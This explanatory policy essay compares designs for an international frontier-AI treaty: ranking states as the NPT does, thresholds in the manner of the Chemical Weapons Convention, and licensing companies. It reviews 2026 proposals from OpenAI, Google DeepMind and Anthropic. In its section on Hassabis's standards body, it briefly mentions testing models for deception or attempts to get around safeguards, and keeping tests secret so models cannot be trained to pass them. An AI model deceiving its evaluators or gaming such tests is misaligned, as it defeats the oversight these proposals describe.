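# Licensing companies instead of ranking states in AI treaty proposals

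## Treaties that bind states and an industry run by companies

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have made several proposals for an international treaty on frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. Under most of these proposals, a developer would have to accept oversight or get permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

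Whoever sets such a threshold must also decide who may cross it. A treaty could reserve that right for certain countries, roughly as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons, or it could license companies that meet a standard, whatever their nationality. A license is conditional permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and the issuer can revoke it. Licensing companies is the less familiar design, partly because treaties do not usually deal with companies.

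### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 rulebook on how states make and interpret treaties, applies only to "treaties between States" (quoted from the UN refugee agency's archived copy). A company cannot join such a treaty, and the treaty normally does not bind it directly. Instead, governments promise one another to make companies do something or stop doing it. Each government then passes a law, which officials enforce against the companies. A state may also have to answer to other states for what its companies do.

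An international rule reaches a factory or a data center in two steps, since the treaty binds states and the states regulate companies. A treaty's designers can treat states differently from each other, or they can treat all states alike and have each one apply different rules to different activities at home. The two best-known weapons treaties of the last sixty years take different approaches.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty sorts states by a date

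The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing on 1 July 1968, has two classes of member. Article IX, as published on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* page of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It names no countries, but only five met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cutoff fell eighteen months before signing began, so no other country could still qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however well it has behaved since.

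The treaty sets out a bargain between the classes. The five agree not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The rest agree not to make or acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their peaceful nuclear activity to check that nobody diverts material into bombs. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and commits members to help with equipment and know-how if they can. Article VI also commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, though this matters most for the five.

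The have-nots' side of this bargain is firmer. Their promises took effect at once, and inspectors check them. The disarmament promise is only to negotiate, with no deadline beyond "an early date" and no inspector. The have-nots also cannot change the terms by outvoting the haves, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

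This is the source of the haves-and-have-nots objection, which is that a treaty takes an advantage some states already hold, fixes it in law and closes it to the rest. In 1968 the five already had their arsenals, and the date only recorded that fact. This does less to explain why the class should have stayed closed ever since, and any AI treaty with a list of privileged countries would face the same objection.

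Companies hardly figure in any of this. A privately owned power reactor in Japan is subject to international inspection because Japan accepted inspection for all peaceful nuclear activity on its territory. The reactor's ownership does not affect Japan's class.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans all its members from making, holding or using chemical weapons, with no privileged class of states. Members that had stockpiles had to destroy them. The last declared stockpile, in the United States, was gone by July 2023, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the inspections. Four states remain outside the treaty: Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan,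 which never signed, and Israel, which signed but has not ratified. Members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with these states, but any of the four can end that restriction by joining.

The treaty's gradations apply to substances. It lists chemicals in three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, nerve agents among them.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
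- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but that industry makes in bulk for ordinary purposes.

A catch-all category below these covers factories that make other organic chemicals on a large scale, because they might be able to switch to making more dangerous ones.

Most of these factories belong to private firms, but the treaty places its duties on governments. *Article VI, Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires "each State Party" to declare the facilities on its territory and let inspectors into them. A government needs power over its own firms to do this, so members must pass laws that bind individuals and companies. They must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW in The Hague. According to the OPCW, the authority can be one or two people inside a ministry in a country with little chemical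 industry.

#### One private plant, from declaration to inspection

Acetone, a common solvent, is on none of the treaty's schedules. But its *Verification Annex, Part IX*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets a threshold of 200 tonnes a year for unscheduled organic chemicals (30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine). An English company's plant that made 1,500 tonnes of acetone last year would be well over the 200-tonne threshold.

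The company reports to the British national authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges firms to supply the information and to admit inspectors. The office deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The information the treaty requires is modest: the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants on it, and output in broad bands. This plant's band would be 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

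The government, not the company, then files the declaration in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. Ninety states eventually declared relevant activities for 2024, but 21 of them missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

OPCW's staff choose plants of this kind at random, with weights for geography and for what they know about each site. No site can get more than two of these routine inspections a year. Each country also has an annual ceiling, covering these plants and Schedule 3 sites together, of three inspections plus 5 percent of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. In 2025 the United Kingdom had 66 organizations declaring organic chemical production and none declaring Schedule 3 production. If each ran a single site, the ceiling would be six. Inspectors visited three. At that rate a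 plant like this one could expect a visit about once in 22 years.

When the plant's turn comes, the OPCW tells the British government at least 120 hours before the inspectors arrive at the plant. They check that the plant's activities match the declaration and, above all, that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. They have 24 hours unless both sides agree to more. They may take samples, as they did at one of the three British plants in 2025. They need the government's agreement to look at records, enter other parts of the site or send a sample to an outside laboratory. The government acts as the intermediary between the inspectors and the firm throughout.

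OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants in the catch-all category, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, though the Director-General warned in March that rising costs and worsening security might prevent it from reaching the 2026 figure. Inspections of ordinary private plants are rare, short and announced five days ahead, so it seems generous to call them a model of rigor, as people who write about AI governance sometimes do. The treaty also lets any member demand a tougher, short-notice inspection in any other member state, but as of October 2025 none had ever done so.

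National governments issue licenses for the most toxic chemicals. In the United Kingdom, anyone who wants to make, hold or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs one, with a few exemptions. In 2025, eleven organizations received individual licenses for pharmaceutical, medical or research work, and two of them could produce the chemicals as well as use them. The treaty limits the purposes and caps the whole country's holdings at one tonne, while the British government decides which laboratories get licenses.

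Neither treaty ranks companies. Under the nuclear treaty, a company's treatment depends on which state it is in and what that state had done by 1967. Under the chemical treaty, it depends on what the company makes and how much, so a multinational and a family firm that make the same amount of the same substance have to declare the same things.

### Who builds frontier AI

Governments developed nuclear weapons, so a treaty that classified governments also classified the weapons' owners. Frontier AI is developed by a small number of companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest firms, because hardly anyone else could afford the computation. He found their supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters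 jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips and systems have one to three. His argument assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites made frontier models cheap, more companies could develop them, and he would expect his proposals to be much less useful.

He expected governments to test OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta next. Two years later, three of the four lead the field. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

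All three companies have the United States as their home state, meaning the state whose law and government have the strongest hold on them. Google DeepMind is a slightly less clear case because it runs from London, but its parent, Alphabet, is Californian. All three are also private, in the sense that no government runs them. This is still true of Anthropic, although it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported a first-day price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

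China's companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of these are some months behind the American leaders. Test scores show the gap but do not convert neatly into months, so a more exact figure would be hard to defend. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to the Chinese ones. The Rundown AI (December 2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Ergo on two coding tests. Europe's main entrant is Mistral, in Paris, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Mistral releases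 open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

The nuclear treaty's template is hard to apply to an industry run by companies. A clause modeled on the 1967 date would have to credit the United States with models its government did not build, then let Washington decide which American companies benefited. The chemical treaty's template fits more easily, since a computation threshold works much like a tonnage threshold, but it too would give every permission to a national government. This raises the question of whether companies that have the capability should also hold the treaty's permissions.

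## What it means to put companies rather than states in tiers

Holding a treaty's permission would be a new position for an AI company. Today's rules and pledges for frontier AI developers mostly add duties or record promises. A company tier would let some companies do what others may not. A design counts as one here if it meets three conditions:

1. An international rule makes companies the holders of the permission.
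2. The criteria for getting it do not refer to a company's nationality.
3. Companies without the permission may not do the activity.

A company tier requires an international rule on which companies get licenses. Britain's licenses for Schedule 1 chemicals do not meet this condition, because Britain could refuse every applicant without breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a company tier, an applicant that met the international standard would be entitled to a license, and a regulator that refused to grant it would break the international rule.

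The nationality condition rules out a list of approved American and Chinese firms. It also rules out a criterion such as "has its headquarters in a well-regulated country", which names no country but still judges the company by its government. Because the condition concerns only what the criteria refer to, it would allow a standard that only companies with plenty of American chips could meet, even though this could close the tier to most of the world in practice.

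The last condition distinguishes a license from a pledge. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. A company that does not join loses no right to train or sell anything.

Imposing extra duties on some companies does not create a tier of this kind either. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework and regularly send summaries to the state of the risks from its internal use of its models. Companies outside that class have more freedom than those inside it. Even a compulsory test may not amount to a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance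 of Frontier AI* reviewed a framework in which a US agency must evaluate frontier models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release them if the agency misses its deadline.

### Five questions that sort the designs

Treaty proposals often mix several designs. Most can be sorted by who holds the permission, who grants it, what it allows, who may qualify, and what everyone else may still do.

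| Design | Holder | Grantor | What it allows | Who may qualify | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tier | A company | An international body, or national regulators applying one international rule | Frontier work in any member country | Any company that meets the standard | Work below the threshold |
| State tier | A state | The treaty itself | Frontier work by the state or its companies | States that fit the treaty's description | Less advanced work, usually under inspection |
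| Jurisdictional certification | A country | An international body | Access for its companies to members' markets or chips | Any country whose AI regulation meets the standard | Work at home without that access |
| National licenses harmonized by treaty | A company | Each country's regulator | Frontier work in that country | Companies the regulator accepts, subject to agreed minimum rules | Work below the threshold |
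| Permit for one data center or model | The owner of the site or model | A regulator | Training at that site, or release of that model | Any site or model that passes | Work that needs no permit |
| One cap for all | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing above the cap | Nobody | Work below the cap |

Company tiers are most easily confused with harmonized national licenses, because a national regulator may issue the license under either system. A harmonized license is valid only in the country that issued it, and that country's regulator may set stricter requirements than the treaty's minimum. A company-tier license is valid in every member country, and no member may add its own conditions to keep a qualified company out. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed is closer to harmonized licensing. It sets one computation threshold for everybody, but a network of national AI safety institutes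 oversees the audits and can pause projects with unacceptable risks.

The proposed International AI Organization would use jurisdictional certification, under which it would never judge individual companies. A careful developer in an uncertified country could change its position only by lobbying its government or moving.

Sorting states into tiers is one of several ways to restrict them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares non-proliferation, verified limits on AI development and use, and an international monopoly. Non-proliferation creates two classes of state. Verified limits could be a cap that applies equally to every state. A monopoly has a single holder, so no other state or company could qualify for permission, however well it behaved.

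#### Permits for sites and models

A license can cover one stage of AI development instead of a whole company. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, showed how setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it could each be licensed separately. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. State legislation already differs in which parties it covers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also covered computing providers and auditors.

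Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers having the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) decide whether each model is safe to release. An established company would have to pass this check again with every new model, while a newcomer could pass with its first. A model permit is therefore less of a privilege than a company license, though a company that can afford a permanent compliance staff will probably find the repeated tests easier.

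The United States came close to such permits in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up voluntary government access to powerful models before release and said that nothing in that scheme authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. Being able to withdraw a model this way gives the government something like a licensing power, despite the order's wording. But the power is national, applies to one model at a time, and has no published standard that a company could meet in advance.

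Some plans license data centers and also offer benefits to states. According to CyberScoop, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues for licensing the data centers that train models and monitoring who trains very capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to such models for peaceful use.

#### One cap, with two states in charge of it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, has published a full draft agreement to cap AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above about 10^24 operations for everyone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent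 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The agreement has no company tier, because no company could buy or earn an exemption from the ban. The two leading states, the United States and China, would have a political privilege as the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states might join the council later. An American company and a Kenyan one would face the same limit, but the US government would have much more influence than Kenya's over when to lift it.

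#### Who could issue a license today

No international body can license an AI company at present, and the official proposals would not create one. More than 30 mostly European countries signed a call for stronger controls in September 2026. It proposed only to explore a new institution, which might set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold, according to Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. Komaitis doubted that even this was needed and preferred to build technical expertise in many connected institutions. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan, but Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agree on independent testing and a US-led body.

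### Drawing the line by company or by model

A licensing system needs a threshold for who has to apply and a standard for which applicants get a license. Most of the published argument is about the threshold. This threshold can be model-based, usually depending on the computation used to train the model, or company-based, depending for instance on how much the developer spends.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for company-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. They write about American law and leave open whether the rules should be light or strict. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

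The case for putting companies in tiers starts with the weaknesses of counting computation. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million). In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also debatable whether the count should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a run that crashed and restarted. And if a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, it is unclear whether a model built on that design with much less computation should be covered too.

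Companies have an interest in which computation is counted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended excluding repeated computation and abandoned branches of a project. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objected that developers could then hide a large part of their work from regulators.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers involve the company as a whole rather than any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method that no single model contains. Two of the company's models might be dangerous only in combination. Rules for the whole company can cover all of these dangers, and regulators do not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

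Fixed computation thresholds also catch more companies over time. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She adds that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can give a model below the threshold much of the larger model's ability. She prefers a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and that a government body keeps up to date.

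#### Turning a spending threshold into a license

All this makes a good case for company-based regulation, but a licensing requirement has to forbid unlicensed companies from doing something. Under the $1 billion wording, a company below the line may train whatever it can afford and has no obligations to the regulator. If the same line triggered a license, an unlicensed company would have to stop its AI spending at $1 billion a year. The rule would limit growth but leave cheap, dangerous training runs legal. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case.

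A higher threshold widens the gap. One 2026 proposal for a licensing regime in California would start with the ten to twelve largest developers, roughly those that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Its list has seven American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four Chinese ones (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu). This spares startups, and such large budgets are hard to hide. But the list leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the Center for American Progress counts among frontier model developers. The proposal would therefore extend coverage when a smaller developer demonstrates a dangerous capability or releases a capable open-weight model. This reintroduces model-based tests, which would bring in smaller developers only after the model exists.

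Different selection criteria produce different groups of companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies for handling severe risks, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. None of these three is on the $10 billion list.

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer by both training compute and revenue. The developer must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates must together have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the definitions apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this.

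Those are good tests for a treaty as well. They count against using measured capability to trigger a license to train, because nobody can measure a model before it exists. Capability makes more sense as a trigger for a license to release. For training, computation still looks like the better trigger despite its faults, and the license's conditions can then apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard that combination as a sensible intermediate step.

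### Four hard cases

The definition can include a government-owned laboratory, as long as the laboratory meets the same standard as a private firm and can lose its license in the same way. A ban on state ownership would not refer to nationality, but it would most affect countries where the state finances most advanced research. An exemption for governments is the greater danger. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, which is understandable in a state law. If a treaty gave every member a similar exemption, governments could do through their own laboratories what unlicensed companies could not, and rich states would gain a privilege that is not in the company criteria.

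A company might be incorporated in Canada and train its model in Norway. A system that puts states in tiers would need a rule for which country counts. Companies could get around a rule based on the place of training by renting computing in a privileged state, or a rule based on the place of incorporation by moving their registration there. If companies are put in tiers instead, the license is valid in both countries, though Norway might still require a separate permit for the data center. If the company needed a new license from each government, the system would be a form of harmonized national licensing.

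The license would not cancel the home state's powers. The American controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied well beyond American territory. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. An international license would have protected the company from this only if the United States had promised not to use such controls against license holders.

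A third difficulty arises when an unlicensed company buys a licensed one. If the license stays with the acquired company, a buyer that failed the safety standard could buy the right to do frontier work. The license must therefore lapse, or at least go back to the licensing body for review, when control of the company changes. SB 53's definition of an affiliate offers usable language for this. It covers anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company, directly or through intermediaries, although SB 53 uses it only to add up revenue.

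The same test would stop a developer from splitting itself into several small companies to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labor law have long dealt with that trick and expect it to be obvious among so few firms. Control is harder to judge when an investor owns a minority of the shares but supplies most of the computing.

In the last case, which is the most damaging to company tiers, a licensee legally trains a model and then publishes its weights, so anyone can download and alter it. Unlicensed companies still may not train such a model themselves, but they no longer need to. SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, a term that covers making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A licensing body could do the same and require separate permission to publish weights. Otherwise, any licensee could end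 the restriction on a capability for everyone by publishing a model that has it.

Permission to publish a model would also have to specify what downloaders may do with it. SB 53 counts the computing used for later modifications together with that used for the original training, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. This leaves some doubt about whether a small firm that downloads a very large model and changes it slightly is a frontier developer. Requiring such firms to hold licenses would bring thousands of ordinary users of open models into the tier. If they are exempt, licensing controls who may first train a frontier model but does little to control who has one afterward.

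## Proposals that give licenses or certificates to AI companies

OpenAI, itself an AI developer, made one of the first prominent calls for an international authority over AI developers. In May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT, its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short statement, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant future AI far more capable than AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can). They expected that superintelligence would eventually need its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

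This authority would cover "any effort" whose capability or computing resources exceeded a threshold. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict deployment and demand a certain level of security. OpenAI did not give a number for the threshold or specify a penalty for defying the authority. It also set no condition on nationality, and "any effort" would include government laboratories as well as companies.

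It is unclear whether this amounts to licensing. OpenAI mentioned licenses only to say that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies that those above it would face them. But a developer above the threshold might need permission before training, or it might only face inspection afterward. The comparison with the IAEA suggests inspection, since the IAEA inspects nuclear plants but leaves licensing to national regulators.

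OpenAI imagined that companies would first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then put them into practice. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and would leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. The statement also suggested two ideas that would not need licenses. Major governments could set up a joint project and bring existing efforts into it, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

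OpenAI was still interested in a global body three years later. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to create such a body, and that China might take part. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) again described the IAEA, which includes China, as the likely model.

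### The G7 lunch and Altman's forum

Heads of government heard the idea on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in France. Altman was the first chief executive to speak at a working lunch, and he suggested an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that the American side discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards.

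The other governments had a pressing reason to listen because the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a week earlier. Lehane said afterward that he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". He described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries", a narrower description than he had given reporters in May. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI was "an American company" governed by US law, though it recognized the sovereignty of the democracies in the room, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

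Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to the OpenAI official who briefed Semafor. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulation, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Its recommendations do not bind its members. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and someone could enforce them.

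#### What Altman would certify

Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. The Arabic version in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* ("How we can make AI safe for everyone") (Altman, 2026), proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. It would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", in the English wording quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

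Under the possible membership system he described, countries would join by following the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would go through regular audits and certification, which would give them reliable access to advanced systems. InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026), a Ukrainian account, summarized the passage the same way.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described Altman's plan as a forum that "certifies countries, companies and safety standards", with access to frontier models and markets as leverage. That is mostly right, since countries and companies would each have a status that depended on following the rules. But Altman did not say who would do the audits, so the forum could certify companies itself or leave this to national regulators or private firms. The only leverage in his article is access to the technology, not to markets.

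This plan could also exclude companies because of their nationality. The article describes certification only for companies inside member countries, which makes the plan a kind of jurisdictional certification with a second check on companies. Altman would start with the countries at the G7 summit and wrote that every country deserves access, but a company's eligibility would still depend first on its government's conduct.

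The certificate also differs from a license to do frontier work because it would give a company access to advanced systems, mostly ones built by others. Access would matter a great deal to a bank in Brazil or a software firm in Kenya, but much less to a developer that trains its own frontier models. Withholding it would therefore mainly penalize users, although developers are the ones who might race ahead unsafely. Altman did suggest that the forum could govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race, but he gave no threshold for which laboratories it would cover and no sanction for one that refused. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centers where companies train their models.

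American leadership could also create a conflict of interest. The day after Altman's article appeared, the Financial Times reported early talks about OpenAI giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, according to InternetUA. If those talks led to a deal, the government leading the forum would own part of a company the forum was supposed to govern.

OpenAI proposed a weaker check for the United States in its June 2026 blueprint, under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models but not block them, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. If both plans were adopted, a company abroad might need a certificate to use a model that an American developer could release without approval.

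By September the emphasis had moved from certificates to compatible standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement one another, and for common measurements and incident reports, none of which is a license. OpenAI still wanted the United States to lead. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, noted that Washington was at the same time tentatively approaching China, including about a possible hotline. In a separate list of policy aims, OpenAI added that international approaches should cover when and how to slow or stop AI development. It also promised to work on voluntary standards with other laboratories whether or not governments helped.

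### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July, two weeks after Altman's article, and signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind. It proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to be substantial because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

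A model that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, would be "Frontier-class", and an organization that had such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks as AI improved, so last year's frontier model could drop out of the class. A fixed computation threshold would not adjust in this way.

Review would begin as a voluntary arrangement:

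1. A Frontier Lab shares a model with the body up to 30 days before release.
2. The body, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs, tests the model for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It can also look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
3. The laboratory and the body deal with any critical vulnerabilities that turn up after release.

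Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models could be required to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The body would consult developers on the first tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them.

A company would earn the title "Frontier Lab" by building a powerful model, and would not need the title to build one. The title would bring some prestige, along with Hassabis's recommended practices, such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details of models. Permission would be given to each model rather than to the company. A startup could train as large a model as it could afford without asking anyone, and would deal with the standards body only if the model scored high enough.

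The plan does little about models that stay inside a company. The compulsory test would apply only to deployment in the US market, so a developer could use an untested model for its own research for months. Hassabis left room for stronger measures if the danger grew, including a coordinated slowdown among the Frontier Labs, but he did not say how the body would enforce a slowdown.

#### An American body for foreign models

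Hassabis wanted the rules to cover frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. As written, this passes the nationality test. But a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to give an unreleased model to a body that worked with the US National Labs on national security. Few Chinese developers would want to do that, and their government might forbid it.

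The penalty for refusing would be exclusion from the American market. That would be serious for OpenAI or Google, but it would matter less to a developer that earned little there. The penalty seems weakest against open-weight models, because it would be hard to apply to one that Americans could download from a server abroad. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

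The plan is less international than the Axios headline suggests. Hassabis told Axios that the body should answer to the US government. He hoped that starting in the US would lead other countries toward shared standards, but he proposed no treaty or international regulator. A country such as Japan or Brazil that wanted the same protection would have to pass its own law or rely on the American tests.

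Hassabis modeled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* as an industry-funded organization that oversees brokerages under the supervision of a federal agency. An American brokerage that deals with the public generally has to be a member of FINRA, and FINRA can expel it, so membership works much like a license for the whole firm. Hassabis kept the industry funding and federal supervision but left out the compulsory membership. If he had included it, membership in his standards body would have worked as a national license for AI companies.

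He wanted the body running before the end of 2026. By September the US government was carrying out a similar voluntary review, with up to 30 days' access to some models before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. A company outside the process therefore cannot find out what it must do to pass.

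### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei would let a federal agency block the release of dangerous models from the start, without the voluntary period that Hassabis had in mind. Axios called his proposal an "FAA for AI", after the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation in the United States. SiliconANGLE described Amodei's approach as more prescriptive than Altman's forum.

The aviation comparison could support either approving AI models or licensing AI companies, because the FAA approves aircraft designs and separately certifies airlines to operate. The power to stop a release, which Axios described, corresponds to approving models. Under that system, a developer would not need the agency's permission to be in the business.

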